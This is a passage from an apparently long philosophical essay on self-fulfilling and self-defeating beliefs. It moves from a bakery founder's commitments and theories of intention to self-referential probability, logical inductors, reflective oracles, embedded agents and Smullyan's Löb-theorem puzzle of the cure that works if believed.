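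Now suppose her confidence limits her effort, so that when her credence in the bakery's survival is p, she puts in a fraction p of full effort. Her response function is then f(p) = 0.1 + 0.3p, and its only fixed point is 1/7, or about 0.14.

| Founder | Credence in survival | Share of full effort | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort follows confidence, and she is accurate | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
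| Effort follows confidence, and she is certain of success | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Effort doesn't depend on confidence | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

The third founder does as well as the self-deceived founder and is also right about her chances. Once her effort no longer depends on her credence, f is flat, meaning her credence doesn't affect her chances, so she can predict her bakery's survival the way she would predict any other bakery's.

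Because believing in something is a choice about resources, Salamon gives it some rules that would be mistakes in forecasting. A person should prefer to believe in good projects over bad ones, even though wanting snow doesn't make snow more probable. Commitments also have strengths rather than probabilities. In her example, Bob is investing deeply in the bakery he is launching and will probably persist through considerable hardship, but he won't be too surprised if it fails. People around him often care more about how committed he is than about his odds. She also advises making commitments public, since others may then join in, and choosing projects that people can easily grasp.

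Other rules apply to both attitudes. If a founder's plan assumes 200 customers a day, the founder's other assumptions about the shop should be consistent with that. Over an eight-hour day that is 25 customers an hour, and one assistant who takes four minutes per sale can serve only 15. Commitments should also respond to experience. Salamon notes that many people used to believe in Marxism and gave it up partly because of Stalin.

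### The three-hour email

The difference between the two attitudes is clearest in Salamon's example of writing a difficult email. She aims to finish in three hours, although she might expect it to take ten. The job takes three hours if the printer works, nobody phones and she doesn't discover that she is confused about something. Three hours is a bad prediction, because many things could slow her down and almost nothing could speed her up, but it is a good target. She can use it to decide how long to look for a word and whether a paragraph deserves a rewrite, so she doesn't waste several minutes on an arbitrary sentence and then hurry through an important one. A ten-hour target would be a poor guide to these decisions, since most of those hours allow for interruptions and surprises.

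She learned to do this partly by spending about 20 hours on difficult games, trying her hardest to win while knowing she probably wouldn't. This was hard at first because missing a target felt like a blow to her ego. Two acquaintances describe learning something similar, and she asks readers for more cases. This thin evidence suggests that some people can learn to separate effort from expectation in a game, but a founder would have to do it for years, with her savings at stake.

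Even someone who has the skill must know which attitude to act on when the target and the prediction differ. One answer, drawn from the email example, is to use the target for choices within the work, such as how long to spend on a sentence, and the prediction for choices about the work, such as when to tell a colleague to expect it. The founder might lay out her counter for 200 customers a day, but she would be foolish to mortgage her house as though they were sure to come.

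A founder who wants staff and investors has an incentive to exaggerate, and talk of "believing in" a business could easily hide the exaggeration. Salamon's test is whether a statement would still have its intended effect if the listeners could see the process that produced it. Suppose the founder tells a baker, "We're going to make the best bread in town." She chose this goal because it is worth working toward, and she privately gives the shop a 0.4 chance of lasting. She hasn't deceived the baker if he would still join after learning all this, but she has if he would join only because he thinks she knows the shop will last. The same sentence might be honest when said to the baker and deceptive when said to a bank.

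The founder can also apply the test to herself. The three-hour target passes because it helps a writer even when she knows she will overrun. The self-deceived founder in the table fails, since she works hard only because she is certain of success, and she would lose that certainty if she saw that she had adopted it to make herself work.

### Intending to quit and expecting to fail

Philosophers have a similar dispute about ordinary intentions. David Velleman holds that an intention is a kind of belief. On his early version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes it, a baker who intends to open at six expects to open at six. She wants this expectation to come true, and she understands that it will make itself true. It moves her to act because people have a general desire to know what they are doing, which she satisfies by doing what she expected. (The robot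 case returns to theories on which beliefs drive action directly.)

Velleman can easily explain why people announce an intention with what sounds like a prediction, "I'm going to open at six", and why it is odd to say "I intend to open at six, but I might not." He has more trouble explaining why only some expectations motivate us. If people generally tend to do what they expect of themselves, a baker who expects to trip over the step should feel some inclination to trip. Michael Bratman calls this the problem of promiscuity. Grice's complaint about bootstrapping also applies. He said such a view makes decision "licensed wishful thinking".

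Bratman himself treats intention as a separate attitude, used for planning. A woman who merely wants to open a bakery can keep weighing that against other things she wants. Once she intends to open it, she doesn't reconsider without good reason, works out how to do it, and rejects plans that conflict with it. She can order an oven in March because she has settled on opening in June. She is much like Salamon's founder, whose plan must also have parts that fit together.

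Bratman has to explain why she should meet such requirements even when they don't serve her. Suppose she has foolishly decided to open on a street with no passing trade. If her decision gave her an extra reason to open there, she could help justify a bad choice just by making it, so Bratman denies that intentions work by adding reasons. In 1987 he defended the requirements by pointing to their long-run benefits. But a habit that usually helps may still harm her on this street, and then he seems to recommend irrational conduct because it comes from a useful habit. He has since argued that coherent plans also let people govern themselves, which is valuable in its own right, and that she can restore coherence by giving up the goal.

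A harder test for both theories is a smoker who has failed to quit five times, intends to quit on Monday and expects to fail. If intending to quit includes believing that he will, he can't have this intention. Velleman replies that such a person intends only to try. Yet if the smoker tries and is smoking again by Thursday, he hasn't done what he intended. Bratman describes a man who intends to post his bills on the way to work but knows he is forgetful. This man may not even expect to try, since he may not remember.

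Another reply uses degrees of belief. Forming the intention may only raise the smoker's credence that he will quit, say from 0.05 to 0.2. This plausibly describes many smokers, but few people would call a credence of 0.2 a belief that he will quit.

A bolder view is that the smoker may believe he will quit, whatever his record. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, hold that an intention is a belief about what one will do, and that practical reasoning makes this belief rational. In earlier work, Marušić argued that a person can believe he will do something without knowing that his intention will be effective, provided he knows that doing it is up to him. Ziska (2015), in *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*, similarly argues that when an action is up to us, we needn't predict it from our intentions. The smoker can then answer "I will quit" as someone deciding the matter. But his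 doctor, who has the same evidence, should still expect him to fail, and it is hard to see how both could be right about whether he will be smoking in a year.

Bratman can allow someone to intend to do something without believing that he will succeed. But he also thinks that plans should be consistent with the planner's beliefs, and a smoker's plan to quit is inconsistent with a conviction that he will still be smoking next month. So Bratman's theory fits a smoker who has no idea whether he will succeed better than one who is sure he won't. Consistency matters in practice because people build other plans on their intentions. For example, if the smoker books a month on a ship that bans cigarettes, that plan relies on him quitting.

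Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, takes a middle position: anyone who intends to act believes that they will, but the belief is no part of the intention. This doesn't help the smoker, who lacks the belief. The founder is better off on all these theories because she can both intend and expect to open each morning. The bakery's survival also depends on customers, so she can intend to run the shop and merely hope that it lasts.

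### Credences in one's own options

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argue, more radically, that while a person is choosing among options, she should not assign any probability to taking any of them. On this view, the founder shouldn't ask how likely she is to open the bakery while she is deciding whether to open it.

Their arguments, as Rabinowicz reconstructs them in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), treat credences as dispositions to bet. Someone with a credence of 0.45 in rain will pay up to 45 for a ticket worth 100 if it rains, and up to 90 for one worth 200, because only the ratio of price to prize matters. Spohn argues that bets on one's own actions don't behave like this. Suppose the founder slightly prefers keeping her job, so that she needs a gain of more than 4 to make opening the better choice. If a ticket costs 10 and pays 15 if she opens, she should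 buy it and open, because she would gain 5. If the ticket costs 4 and pays 6, the ratio is the same, but she should refuse it because she would gain only 2, so no single betting rate fits both choices.

Rabinowicz objects that this assumes she is certain to open once she has bought the first ticket. She could buy the ticket and still doubt that she will decide to open. If she is certain that she will always do what is best, she already has a firm credence about her own choice, which is what the argument was supposed to exclude.

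In Levi's argument, a founder who prefers opening the bakery to keeping her job is offered a ticket that pays 100 if she opens. She controls both whether she buys the ticket and whether she opens, so she can do both and lose nothing at any price up to 100. Her betting rate is therefore 1, and if betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will open. But Levi also holds that an action is a real option only if the agent thinks she might do it. So keeping her job isn't an option, and she has nothing to decide. The same would be true of every choice, and the rules of rational choice would never exclude any option.

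Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds that someone can have such credences without contradicting herself if she doesn't use them to evaluate her options, but then they are a "useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation.

Rabinowicz replies that the founder can be willing to buy the ticket and open the bakery without being willing to buy the ticket on its own. A driver behind a slow lorry may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he shouldn't accelerate. Levi answers that if the founder considers the ticket on its own, she is treating the opening as outside her control and has stopped deliberating about it.

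In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek uses probability theory to argue against the thesis. If it were true, he says, people would have gaps in their credences whenever they deliberated, and the foundations of Bayesian theory don't allow gaps. For instance, the usual formula for the bakery's chance of surviving if she opens it divides the probability that she opens it and it survives by the probability that she opens it. Without a probability that she opens it, the formula gives no answer, and she needs one to decide. In a reply to Hájek, Vavova sums up his verdict on the thesis as "theoretically bankrupt".

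Rabinowicz, who also rejects the thesis, thinks its defenders can survive this objection by treating the conditional probability as basic. But they have to be careful about which conditional probabilities they allow. Suppose the founder thinks her brother will move back to town with probability 0.8 if she opens and 0.2 if she doesn't, and that she will open with probability 0.8 if he moves back and 0.2 if he doesn't. Together, these probabilities imply a credence of 0.5 that she will open, which is the kind of credence the thesis rules out.

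Such numbers may also be useful. While the founder is still undecided, she may have to say today whether she wants to renew the parking permit at her office, and it would help to know how likely she is to stay. Levi can reply that if she will decide about the bakery next month, she can predict that choice just as she would predict someone else's. If she is deciding now, she can choose a combination, such as opening the bakery and dropping the permit. This works for one permit, but if a hundred smaller choices depend on the bakery, she would have to settle all of them together, and a rough estimate of what she will do would save her a lot of work.

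### Predictions that the agent can overturn

The philosopher Jenann Ismael explains why it is so hard to know one's own future choices, and her explanation still allows credences about them. An embedded agent's predictions can interfere with what they describe. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael calls the interference positive when a belief is self-fulfilling, as when a man's insecurity about keeping his lover drives her away, and negative when the belief is self-defeating. In an example of negative interference, a woman spends all night over a big decision and settles on the cautious choice. Her partner says, "Oh, I knew you'd do that", and in a burst of anger she does the opposite.

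More information wouldn't have made the partner's prediction reliable, because the woman could have used any prediction as a reason to do something else. Ismael concludes that an agent can't form stable beliefs about her future, since that future is no more settled than her decisions. She uses this to explain why the future seems open and the past fixed, even if the laws of physics are deterministic. The universe began in a highly ordered state, so things carry traces of what happened earlier, as a beach carries footprints. People's actions leave traces only at later times, so their thinking can interfere only with the future.

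Her conclusion is stronger than her argument supports. A baker who predicts that she will open at six could defy that prediction, but she usually doesn't, and then her prediction was both stable and right. Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes the more modest claim that if an agent is free to choose, full information about her and her situation will not *always* be enough to predict what she does.

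Ismael's argument about the moment of decision is stronger. Facts about a person's history bear on her choice only through what she decides, so she can set them aside while she is deciding. She will be right about whatever she concludes she is deciding to do. Ismael cites James Joyce, among others, for the logic of this. Askell notes that Joyce agrees with Hájek that people can have credences in their own options. Ismael's point supports that view, because if a belief about one's present decision can't be wrong, accuracy is no reason to forbid it.

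### Whether the commitment will last

Ismael observes that people decide to stop gambling and then never stop. Hunger, mood and weakness of will can affect what people do without changing what they decided. The founder may therefore ignore evidence about what she will decide today, but not evidence about whether she will stick to that decision through a bad winter.

In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), White asks whether a person can treat her own likely choices as given and still acknowledge that they are hers and that she is responsible for them. A founder who says, "I'd probably give up in February, so there's no point in starting", is being somewhat evasive, because she treats giving up as an event outside her control. White grants that this worry has some force but argues that it doesn't rule out all use of self-prediction in deliberation.

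The founder can hardly avoid predicting her own effort, because her 0.4 chance of success assumed three years of full effort. Let h be the chance that she keeps the effort up, and suppose that giving up is as bad for the bakery as making the minimum effort throughout. Then the bakery's chance is 0.4h + 0.1(1 − h), or 0.1 + 0.3h. Her belief about h may affect h. If she expects to last, she signs a three-year lease and tells everyone she knows, which gives her a 0.9 chance of lasting. If she expects to give up, she rents by the month and keeps quiet, and her chance of lasting is 0.3. Either expectation is accurate if she holds it. The bakery's chance is 0.37 in the first case and 0.19 in the second, so she rightly expects it to fail in both. Separating her effort from her confidence in the bakery removed one self-fulfilling belief, but her belief about whether she will keep the effort up is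 still self-fulfilling.

This second belief is easier to deal with in one respect, because she can sign a lease without first believing that she will last. Her chance of lasting improved because of the lease and the announcements. If signing makes h 0.9 whatever she believes, she should sign and then expect to last. She doesn't need to predict whether she will sign, because she can decide that herself. Salamon's advice to make commitments public is useful for the same reason.

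The smoker has fewer such options. He can throw away his cigarettes and tell his family, but he can buy another packet tomorrow, and whether he does may depend on whether he expects to. Even if he calls his resolve a commitment instead of a prediction, he still has to work out what to predict. His five failures support a low credence in success, and if that low credence makes a sixth failure more likely, he faces the climber's problem again every day.

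## A statement about one's own credence: beliefs that defeat themselves

The climber and the bakery founder could each find a credence that would stay accurate once they held it, but some statements allow no such credence. Let X be the statement "my credence in X is below 1/2". If a woman's credence in X is 0.3, then X is true, and she should be certain of it. But once her credence is 1, X is false, so her credence should be 0. At 0, X is true again, so her credence should return to 1, and it never settles.

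The response function f(p) is 1 if p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. It has no fixed point, because a fixed point would have to be 0 or 1, the only values f takes, but f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0. The theorem that guarantees a fixed point requires a continuous function, and f jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 1/2 without meeting the diagonal.

The jump causes the trouble, since a self-defeating belief can be stable if its curve is unbroken. Suppose f fell in a straight line from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51. It would cross the diagonal at 0.5, so a credence of 0.5 would be accurate. The woman would still have trouble finding this credence by repeated correction, because the slope there is −50. Starting from 0.501, she would go to 0.45, then to 1, then to 0.

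A situation at work can produce the same curve as X, even though X looks like a word game. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) adapts an example from Greaves in which an employee is up for promotion. Her insecure boss promotes only people who seem to lack confidence, and she can't fake it, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. The statement "I will be promoted" doesn't mention anyone's credence, so banning statements that refer to themselves wouldn't solve her problem. Campbell-Moore adds that a language with such a ban couldn't express many ordinary claims about probability.

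### Credences that break the laws of probability

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* explains that the statement X, "My credence in X is below 1/2", brings two plausible requirements into conflict. One is that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability, so that her credences in X and not-X add up to 1. The other is *introspection*, which requires her to be certain of what her credences are. If her credence in X is below 1/2, introspection makes her certain of X, so her credence in X is 1, which is a contradiction. If it is 1/2 or more, introspection makes her certain of not-X, so her credence in X is 0, which is also a contradiction.

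The philosopher Michael Caie argued in 2013 that it can be rational to break the laws of probability here. One of his arguments, which Campbell-Moore sets out, is about accuracy. Since the woman's credence in X determines whether X is true, Caie scores each pair of credences only in the situation that would exist if she held them. Let x be her credence in X and y her credence in not-X. If x is 1/2 or more, X is false, and her total squared error is x² + (1 − y)². If x is below 1/2, X is true, and her error is (1 − x)² + y².

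| Credence in X | Credence in not-X | X is | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | true | 2.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | true | 0.72 |
| 0.49 | 0 | true | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | false | 2.00 |

The best pair is 1/2 in X and 1 in not-X, which adds up to 1.5. The best pair that obeys the laws of probability is 1/2 and 1/2, which has twice the error. On Caie's view, then, the employee should be certain, correctly, that she won't be promoted, but also give promotion an even chance.

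People who break the laws of probability usually expose themselves to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. In this case, obeying the laws doesn't prevent such a loss. Suppose the employee trades tickets that pay 100 if a claim is true, at prices set by her credences, with a bookmaker who knows those credences. If her credences in X and not-X are both 1/2, he sells her a ticket on X for 50 and buys one on not-X from her for 50. X is false, so she loses 50 on each. If her credences are 1/2 and 1, which breaks the laws, she loses only the 50 on X. Campbell-Moore shows that a bookmaker can exploit any credences in such a case, and suggests that the agent should not bet according to them.

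Caie's way of scoring gives stranger results in other cases. The best credence by this method is 1/2 in X but 0 in "X, and 1 = 1", although the two are obviously equivalent. If credences could be any numbers, the best credence in "my credence in this is above −1/4 and below 1/2" would be −1/4, which makes the statement false and gives a squared error of 1/16. The results can also depend on how one measures error. Let D be true if the agent's credence in D is at most 0.5, or if it is at most 0.6 and her credence in not-D is at least 0.2. Total squared error is lowest with credences of 0.6 in D and 0.2 in not-D, at 0.2, compared with 0.25 for credences of 0.5 and 0. Total absolute error is lowest with credences of 0.5 and 0, at 0.5, compared with 0.6 for credences of 0.6 and 0.2.

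A small change to X produces a more serious problem. Let Y be "my credence in Y is at most 1/2". A credence of 1/2 makes Y true, with a squared error of 0.25, and every other credence has a larger error. But an agent who holds this credence is only half confident that her credence in Y is at most 1/2, so she violates introspection. Caie also argued for breaking the laws of probability because they conflict with introspection, but Campbell-Moore points out that Caie's scoring rule conflicts with it too.

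Campbell-Moore would instead have the agent judge credences by how accurate they look from her present ones, much as Konek and Levinstein do in the garden of imps. This avoids Caie's odd results but doesn't give her a stable credence in X. If she knows her credence is 0.3, a credence of 1 looks best, but if she knows it is 1, a credence of 0 looks best.

Campbell-Moore also develops a theory in which a state of belief is a set of credences. For example, if a woman's state is the set containing 0 and 1, correcting each member turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which leaves the set unchanged. Her state is stable, but she no longer has a single degree of belief in X.

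### Learning that one is reliably wrong

Someone might learn that anyone with a confident opinion about X is wrong. People sometimes learn something similar about their own judgment on a whole subject. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish learning that a faculty is *unreliable*, meaning that it doesn't track the truth well, from learning that it is *anti-reliable*, meaning that it tends to produce false beliefs. They argue that the two discoveries call for very different responses.

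Suppose a doctor learns that her hunches about a rare disease are no better than guesses. She should ignore them and go by how common the disease is. If she learns instead that four out of five of her hunches are wrong, she can use them by believing the opposite. But this works only if that error rate applies to her first impressions. If it applies to her *final* beliefs, reversing them gives her new final beliefs, and the error rate applies to those too.

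Egan and Elga prove limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably consider herself to be. Squared error gives a simple limit of this kind. If a woman's credence in a claim is c, she expects an error of c(1 − c)² + (1 − c)c², which simplifies to c(1 − c). This is never more than 0.25, and for a credence of 0.9 it is 0.09, like the confident climber's. But if her credence in X is 0.9, her actual error is 0.81. She can't know what X means, know her own credence and still expect an error of only 0.09.

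In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) attributes to Egan and Elga the view that it is never rational to believe oneself an anti-expert. He disagrees, and describes cases in which this belief makes real people more rational. The disagreement may be partly about which beliefs a person must expect to be wrong to be an anti-expert. A hiker whose sense of direction usually points the wrong way is better off knowing it, since she can walk the other way. But after making that correction, she doesn't expect her final belief about the route to be wrong.

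Neither view helps much with X. The doctor can doubt the study that found her anti-reliable, but confident opinions about X are wrong by definition. The woman has to give up either having a confident opinion or knowing exactly what her opinion is.

### Suspending judgment

Philosophers who treat belief as all-or-nothing often recommend having no opinion. Tal and Silva discuss a case, based on one by the medieval logician John Buridan, in which Galileo considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If he believes it, it is false. He doesn't believe it, so it is true, and he can see that it is. His evidence therefore conclusively supports a sentence that would become false if he believed it.

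Tal and Silva draw on Earl Conee, who argued that Galileo should withhold judgment. Conee distinguishes having evidence that establishes a claim from having sufficient reason to believe it. In his view, reasons to believe something concern gaining knowledge, and Galileo can't gain knowledge by adopting a belief he knows will be false. Tal and Silva turn this into a rule that it is rational to believe a claim only if the evidence strongly supports it and the person is in a position to know it.

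They then apply the rule to a claim that will be true if and only if the agent believes it, when her other evidence is evenly balanced. Under the rule, she must withhold judgment. As with the rich man's offer, doing so makes the claim false, so she must then disbelieve it. She has had to adopt an attitude that she knew she would have to abandon at once. That was the objection to simply following the evidence in Galileo's case, so the more complicated rule has lost its advantage.

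Tal and Silva also question whether constant revision is so bad. If Galileo's sentence means "I do not *now* believe this", its truth can change from moment to moment, as the weather does. It isn't irrational to keep updating beliefs about the weather.

Tal and Silva consider dropping the requirement of evidential support, so that a belief is rational whenever the person is in a position to know it. This gives attractive answers in both cases, but then no false belief is rational, however good the evidence for it. A weaker version permits a belief unless it is rational for the person to think she isn't in a position to know it. They object that one-year-olds don't have the concept of being in a position to know, so this version seems to permit them to believe anything.

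Withholding judgment works for Galileo because it differs from both belief and disbelief. It is harder to apply to X, because its natural numerical equivalent is a credence of 1/2, which makes X false. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, nevertheless defends suspending judgment about a similar case called the Probabilistic Liar. Suspending judgment about X could instead mean lacking a credence in it altogether, but then X is still false, because someone without a credence in X doesn't have a credence below 1/2. Once she works this out, she has excellent evidence for a credence of 0, which would make X true.

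### Filling the gap in the curve

Logicians and computer scientists have found ways to keep both definite credences and the laws of probability by weakening the agent's knowledge of itself. Each method provides a different reason for adding a vertical line to the graph of f, which runs along the top until p reaches 1/2 and then continues along the bottom. The line joins the two pieces at 1/2, so that f(1/2) can be anything from 0 to 1, and the graph now crosses the diagonal at 1/2. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's, guarantees a fixed point for graphs with vertical stretches like this one.

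Paul Christiano and three co-authors (2013) consider a system that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a language, including sentences about those probabilities. X prevents the system from being certain of every exact probability it assigns. So they require only that if a sentence's probability lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does.

1. If the probability of X were 0.3, it would lie between 0.2 and 0.4. The system would be certain of this and therefore certain of X, so the probability of X would be 1. The same argument rules out every value below 1/2.
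2. If the probability of X were 0.7, the system would be certain that it lay between 0.6 and 0.8. It would then be certain that X was false, so the probability would be 0. The same argument rules out every value above 1/2.
3. The probability of X must therefore be 1/2. The system is certain that it lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001. But every open interval around 1/2 also contains numbers below 1/2, so the system can be unsure which side of 1/2 it is on. It gives "below 1/2" a probability of 1/2, which is the probability it gives X.

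Christiano and his co-authors prove that all sentences can have suitable probabilities at once. For any assignment of probabilities P that obeys the laws of probability, they consider the set of assignments that also obey these laws and give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "P gives this sentence a probability strictly between a and b". P meets the requirement if it belongs to its own set. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that such a P exists.

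The system still makes small mistakes about itself. Let G be the statement "the probability of G is less than 1". If the probability of G were less than 1, the system would be certain of that, so it would be certain of G and the probability would be 1. The probability of G must therefore be 1, so the system is certain of G even though G is false. The mistake is small because the system is also certain that the probability is above 0.999 and above any other number less than 1. The system also can't be certain both that it obeys the laws of probability and that it meets the requirement. If it were, it could follow this argument, conclude that the probability of G is 1, and reject G. The theorem proves that suitable probabilities exist but doesn't provide a way to compute them.

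*Logical inductors* are algorithms that compute their credences. Each day, a logical inductor sets prices for tickets that pay 1 if a mathematical statement is true, and uses these prices as its credences. The traders are computer programs that look for mispriced tickets. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows that these prices come to include good information about themselves. If a statement's price lies between a and b, with a small margin on each side, the inductor gives a price close to 1 to the statement that the price is in that range. Over time, the margin can shrink to zero while this second price approaches 1.

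The inductor can also price a version of X. Suppose each day has a statement that is true if and only if its own price that day is below 0.8. If the price stayed near 0.7, the statements would all be true, and a trader could make about 0.3 per ticket by buying. If it stayed near 0.9, they would all be false, and a trader could make about 0.9 per ticket by selling. To prevent unlimited profits, the price has to converge to 0.8. The same holds for any threshold p between 0 and 1. *A Formal Approach* describes a human version, in which someone asks you how likely it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow".

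A trader could still profit by buying whenever the price was 0.7999 and selling whenever it was 0.8001, but only if it could switch abruptly at 0.8. The definition of a trader rules this out by requiring its orders to change continuously with the price, so it can only buy gradually less as the price approaches 0.8. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's theorem shows that suitable prices exist each day. However, the guarantee covers only the long run, so the price could be far from 0.8 for a very long time. The known algorithm is also much too slow to use.

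*Reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, are imaginary devices that answer questions about computer programs. A program can query the oracle about whether a program M will output 1 with a probability greater than p. M may itself toss coins and query the oracle. If M always finishes, the oracle answers "yes" when the probability is above p and "no" when it is below p, and may answer at random when it is exactly p.

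A program can query an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle returns "yes" with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above 1/2, the oracle would have to return "yes", which would make 1 − r equal to 0. If 1 − r were below 1/2, the oracle would have to return "no", which would make 1 − r equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold in the query. If the threshold were 0.8 instead, the oracle would return "yes" with probability 0.2.

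Kakutani's theorem shows that an oracle can answer all such questions consistently, but there may be several ways to do it. If the program outputs 1 when the oracle answers "yes" and 0 when it answers "no", the oracle can always answer "yes", always answer "no" or give either answer at random with equal probability. These match the three fixed points in the football team example. No ordinary computer can implement a reflective oracle, and a program can't use one to find out whether a probability is exactly 1/2, because a random "yes" or "no" looks the same as a definite one.

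All three repairs put the credence in X at 1/2, or close to it, and all of them prevent the agent from using its credence as a perfectly sharp switch. In the 2013 system, the agent's knowledge of its own probabilities stops short of exact values. In a logical inductor, the traders can't react abruptly to tiny changes in price. A reflective oracle answers at random when the probability equals the threshold. In each case the agent can still know its credence to as many decimal places as it likes, at least in the long run. (FixDT, the decision theory in the robot case, deals with the same difficulty by requiring continuity.)

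The repairs differ in whether 1/2 is an accurate credence. The program that consults a reflective oracle outputs 1 half the time, so 1/2 is the true chance of that output. The logical inductor's statement is either true or false each day, depending on whether its price is just above or just below the cutoff. The inductor can't tell which, but anyone who reads the price to full precision can.

Real people don't know their credences to many decimal places, so this is a reasonable description of her position. But the repairs avoid the paradox by ruling out exact knowledge of her own credence. If she had that knowledge, none of them would give her a stable belief.

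### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent among other agents constantly faces similar questions, because the others may be predicting it while it predicts them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles to build a theory of such agents. Its embedded Bayesian agents spread their credence over "universes" that include the agents themselves, so they assign probabilities to their own future actions. Levi and Spohn held that a deliberating person should not do this.

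The main results depend on a condition called the *grain of truth*, which requires the agent to give some credence to the universe it is actually in. If it does, its predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the other agents are also learning and changing. This condition is hard to meet because one agent's list of possible universes may include a second agent whose own list includes the first. AIXI can't meet the condition when the other agents are also AIXI, because its list doesn't include them.

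The first half of the theory assumes the grain of truth, and the second half constructs agents that have it. These agents give some credence to every computable universe, and more to simpler ones. Reflective oracles allow them to give credence to universes that contain other agents of the same kind, so the agents can predict one another consistently.

Because such an agent treats its own choices as evidence about others' choices, it may cooperate when defecting is the standard game-theoretic choice. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever its twin does. But if its twin makes the same choice with probability m, the expected value of cooperating is 3m, and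 that of defecting is m + 4(1 − m), or 4 − 3m. The agent should cooperate if m is above 2/3.

This calculation uses *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Supporters of *causal decision theory* object that the agent's choice doesn't affect its twin's, so it should defect. The theory of embedded agents adopts the evidential view. Under its simplicity-weighted credences, an agent's behaviour provably always carries some information about its surroundings, because universes containing similar agents are simpler to describe. This supports treating one's own choices as evidence, but a causal decision theorist could accept this result and still defect.

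Agents with a grain of truth also provably converge to what the paper calls a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's behaviour is approximately the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with those of others. The equilibrium doesn't require an agent to be right about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

These agents need a reflective oracle, so no real machine can run them. The paper offers them as a possible ideal for systems that learn among other learners. They also handle X as the oracle does. Suppose the employee is such an agent and her boss is a program that consults the same oracle about her credence. Her credence can settle at 1/2, where the oracle answers at random and the boss promotes her half the time. The paradox would return if the boss could detect whether her credence was exactly 1/2,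 but no program that relies on the oracle can do that.

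## The cure that works if believed: Löb's theorem

The employee in the last case couldn't settle on any belief about her promotion. A patient in *Forever Undecided* (1987), a puzzle book by the logician Raymond Smullyan, comes to believe firmly that a cure will work, though he had no evidence that it would. He has rheumatism and asks his doctor whether the mineral baths on a certain island would help. The doctor replies that the cure is largely psychological: "If you believe that the cure will work, then it will work."

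The man trusts his doctor completely, so he goes to the island and takes the baths. The cure needs several weeks to work, and the next day he starts to worry. He has no evidence that it will work or that he will ever believe it will. For all he knows, he will go on doubting, and his doubts will make the cure fail.

Every native of the island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. One of them hears the man's story and says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." The native may be a knave, but after thinking it over, the man concludes that the cure will work. If the doctor was right that believing in the cure makes it work, it then works.

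### The patient's reasoning

The man can reach this conclusion because he reasons unusually well, including about himself. He has four abilities:

1. He believes every truth of elementary logic, and if he believes p and believes "if p, then q", he comes to believe q.
2. He knows that he draws such conclusions.
3. If he believes p, he comes to believe that he believes p.
4. He knows that he notices his beliefs in this way.

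Smullyan calls someone with these abilities a "reasoner of type 4". The man also needs a sentence k that he knows to be equivalent to "if I believe k, the cure will work". He can take k to be "this native is a knight", which is true exactly when the native's statement is true, because knights tell the truth and knaves lie. The argument works even if the island's rules don't hold, as long as the man believes they do.

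In the table below, C means "the cure will work", Bp means "I believe p, now or at some later time", and the arrow means "if … then".

| Line | Conclusion | In plain words | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BC → C | If I believe the cure will work, it will. | The doctor |
| 2 | k is equivalent to (Bk → C) | The native is a knight exactly if his statement is true. | The island's rules |
| 3 | Bk → B(Bk → C) | If I believe he is a knight, I will believe what he said. | Line 2, abilities 2 and 3 |
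| 4 | Bk → BBk | If I believe he is a knight, I will notice that I do. | Ability 4 |
| 5 | Bk → BC | I will then combine these two beliefs and believe the cure will work. | Lines 3 and 4, ability 2 |
| 6 | Bk → C | So if I believe he is a knight, the cure will work. | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | k | That is what he said, so he is a knight. | Lines 2 and 6 |
| 8 | Bk | I now believe he is a knight. | Line 7, ability 3 |
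| 9 | C | So the cure will work. | Lines 6 and 8 |

In lines 3 to 6, the man works out what would follow if he believed the native, without assuming that the native is honest. By line 6, he has shown that the native's statement is true, so he must conclude that the native is a knight. He then notices that he believes this, so the condition in line 6 is met. He never learns anything about mineral baths, and he uses the doctor's statement only once, to get from line 5 to line 6.

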